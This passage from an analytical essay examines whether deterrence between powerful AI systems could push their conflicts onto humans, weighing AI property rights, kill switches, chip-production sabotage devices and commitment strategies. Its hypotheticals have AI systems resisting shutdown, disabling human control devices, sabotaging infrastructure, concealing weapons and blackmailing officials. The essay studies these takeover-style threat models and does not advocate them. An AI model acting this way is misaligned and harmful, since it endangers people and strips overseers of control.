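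They doubt that a legal promise not to shut AI systems down would solve this, because people might break it as the systems became more capable. They would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. For example, people might supply computing power in return for a new medicine. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides would gain from making more of them.

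Their worked example gives both sides 4 for each round of honest trade. A surprise attack gives the attacker 10 and the victim nothing, while a mutual attack gives each side 2. Three rounds of trade bring 12, which is more than the 10 from a surprise attack. But this comparison counts 10 as the attacker's whole payoff even in the final round. If an attacker could keep the 8 from two rounds of trade, attacking in the third would bring its total to 18 instead of 12. Its partner would foresee this and attack sooner.

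Salib accepts in the interview that a war with a predictable date would start immediately, for the same reason. His argument depends on trade that might continue indefinitely. Even then, he and Goldstein acknowledge that each side would attack if it expected the other to attack. They hope that granting rights early, before AI systems become dangerous, would show that people intended to cooperate.

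Trade could stop Alder from starting a contest, because Alder would lose the trade if it harmed its partners. In the top row of the first table, trade worth more than 3 would be enough. But the model has only two players, as Salib acknowledges, and treats humanity as one of them. Alder could keep trading with the people who maintain its data centres while sabotaging the dam that powers Birch. If it had never traded with the town near the dam, it would have no trade there to lose.

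A two-player model leaves out rivalries with third parties, which matter even in Salib's own example. He points out that the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without meeting serious military resistance, but prefers to buy its coffee. Although that is a fair description of the two countries today, the United States helped to overthrow Guatemala's government during the Cold War, partly because it feared communist influence there. Trade gave the United States a reason not to plunder Guatemala, but it did not keep Guatemala out of the contest with the Soviet Union.

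It is also unclear how long AI systems would want to trade with people. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at a job. In Salib's example, Alice is the world's best tax lawyer and charges $2,000 an hour. She could prepare her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $1,000 in fees. Betty needs an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires Betty. A brilliant AI system might likewise pay people to sweep its server rooms.

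Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is possible, but not that Betty can live on her pay. If a machine could do a day's sweeping for 50 cents, including the value of whatever else it could have done in that time, nobody would pay a person more than that. Salib agrees that wages could fall below what people need to survive, and that explaining a task to people might cost more than the work was worth. He and Goldstein recognise that trade would fail if AI systems were short of something people need to live, such as energy. They reply that a powerful system might end the shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors.

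In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi also wants AI systems to earn wages and own property, but he distinguishes his proposal from theirs, which envisions AI systems that still want to employ people. If those jobs disappeared, people would have to live on what they already owned, and would be safe only if the AI systems respected their property. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI systems would do so.

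Deterrence could weaken the case for trade in another way. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves, partly because a system that could easily coordinate with many copies of itself might have less reason to stay at peace with people. But Alder needs copies in many places to survive an attack by Birch. The copies that protect each system from the other could therefore make both less dependent on people.

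### Human weapons and control of hardware

People might protect themselves by imposing losses on AI systems that engage in contests. AI systems run on hardware that people built, in buildings that people can enter, and governments still have armies. Salib and Goldstein note that an emergency switch for shutting down a dangerous AI system could be useful even if it often failed. If a switch had a one in ten chance of making Alder lose 40, Alder's expected loss would be 4, which is enough to stop the contest in the first table.

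They also suggest a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. Using it would hurt AI systems badly but people much less, because most ordinary computing uses other chips. They compare it to a nuclear second strike. They call their suggestions sketches and note that they are not military strategists.

This leverage weakens if attackers can hide, which Clarke and Whittlestone expect AI to make easier. If people could identify Alder only half the time, its expected loss from retaliation would fall from 4 to 2, and the contest would begin after all. Alder might also disable the device before acting.

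A threat to ruin chip production would punish Birch for something Alder had done. Birch would have a reason to restrain Alder, which would help people, but an equally good reason to join Alder in getting rid of the device. The factories and the people who work in them would also become more tempting targets.

Human leverage would not protect everyone equally either. Only a few countries make advanced chips or host large data centres. Their governments might threaten to retaliate for an attack on their own citizens but hesitate to lose a whole industry over an attack on a village abroad.

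The danger of escalation could protect people even if they had no weapons. In the first table, raising that risk from 0.5 to 1 per cent is enough to stop Alder. Birch might create such a risk by treating the people around its dam as its own, as NATO did with West Germany. A weaker party can sometimes be safer when a wider war seems more likely, as in Kapur's account of Pakistan. But the risk has to be real, and large numbers of people would probably die if Alder and Birch fought an all-out war.

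### Systems that serve or value people

The outlook is better if AI systems care about people. If Alder gives human harm a weight of 0.1, it leaves the town near the dam alone. If both systems gave that weight to harm to anyone, neither would start this contest anywhere.

Developers might instead build systems that care about some people more than others. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI systems can serve their users faithfully and still conflict, because the users want different things. Suppose Alder gives harm to Ardia's people a weight of 0.1, Birch gives harm to Belmar's people the same weight, and neither gives any weight to harm to Cassa's people. On the first table's scale, a contest that harmed Ardia's people would be worth −2 to Alder, while the same contest in Cassa would be worth 3. Partly succeeding at making AI systems care about people could therefore push harm onto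 countries without advanced AI of their own.

The AI Futures Project story has a mild version of this. Elara-3, the good system, serves the United States and its allies. Billions of people in other countries have no system representing them at the negotiations.

Caring about people also makes a system easier to coerce. Suppose Birch gives human harm a weight of 0.1, Alder gives it none, and Alder threatens to do 50 units of harm to people unless Birch gives up some chips. If Birch believed the threat, it would give up chips worth up to 5 to prevent the harm.

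Birch has some reason to doubt Alder's threat. If Birch refuses, Alder gains nothing by carrying out the threat, and it would still incur the direct cost of 2 and an escalation risk worth 5. Alder would have to convince Birch that it would act anyway, perhaps by setting up a program to do so automatically. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project story also points out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to show Elara-3 that they possess terrible weapons, which they have been trying to conceal from everyone.

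Birch could defend itself by committing never to give in to threats against people. Hammond and colleagues note that commitments can be used for both threats and defense, and compare the defensive kind to a refusal to negotiate with terrorists. If Alder knew about Birch's commitment, it would have no reason to make the threat. If each system committed before learning of the other's commitment, Alder would carry out the threat, harming people without getting Birch to give in.

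A Birch that was indifferent to people would be harder to blackmail, but it would not be preferable, because it would also start contests of its own. A Birch that cared about people could threaten to retaliate if Alder harmed them, which would raise the risk of escalation for Alder. The people in most danger might be those Birch valued enough to make concessions for but would not defend.

Coercion need not involve mass death. Hammond and colleagues mention threats to reveal private information that AI surveillance has collected, and attacks on AI systems that work for particular people. Alder might blackmail the official who decides how much electricity Birch receives, making this hostage act as its proxy.

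### When displacement is likely

Contests between AI systems would be most likely to fall on people under the following conditions:

- Alder and Birch fear each other enough to avoid a direct attack, and would otherwise have attacked each other instead of competing at people's expense.
- People still hold something the systems want, can do something useful for them, or matter to one of them.
- Neither system values or protects the particular people who would be harmed.
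- Those people cannot identify the attacker, or cannot make it pay.
- The systems can keep a contest limited but cannot settle the dispute by agreement.

This combination may exist only in a middle range of AI ability. Less capable systems could not ignore human retaliation, and people might switch them off. Much more capable systems might bargain so well that they had nothing left to fight about, and people would then have to worry about the terms of the bargain. Salib and Goldstein also expect their proposal to matter most for systems of moderate power. If AI improves quickly, it might not stay in the middle range for long.

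The case for displacement rests on analogy, because nobody has observed independent AI systems deterring each other, let alone moving a contest onto people as a result. The AI Futures Project's story has the deal hold largely because that was easier to model, and its author thinks the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war. Such a story can show that a chain of events is coherent, but it is very weak evidence that the chain is likely.

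The Cold War is better evidence because it happened, but it doesn't establish whether deterrence made the superpowers intervene more. The analogy is also imperfect, because people might have less to offer AI systems than Angola's armed movements had to offer the Soviet Union and the United States.

Researchers could test part of the argument with present-day AI by adding a weaker third player to Payne's two-player crisis games and varying how much damage the two strong players could do to each other. If attacks on the third player increased as the strong players became more vulnerable to each other, that would be the first direct evidence of displacement in AI systems, though only in a game.
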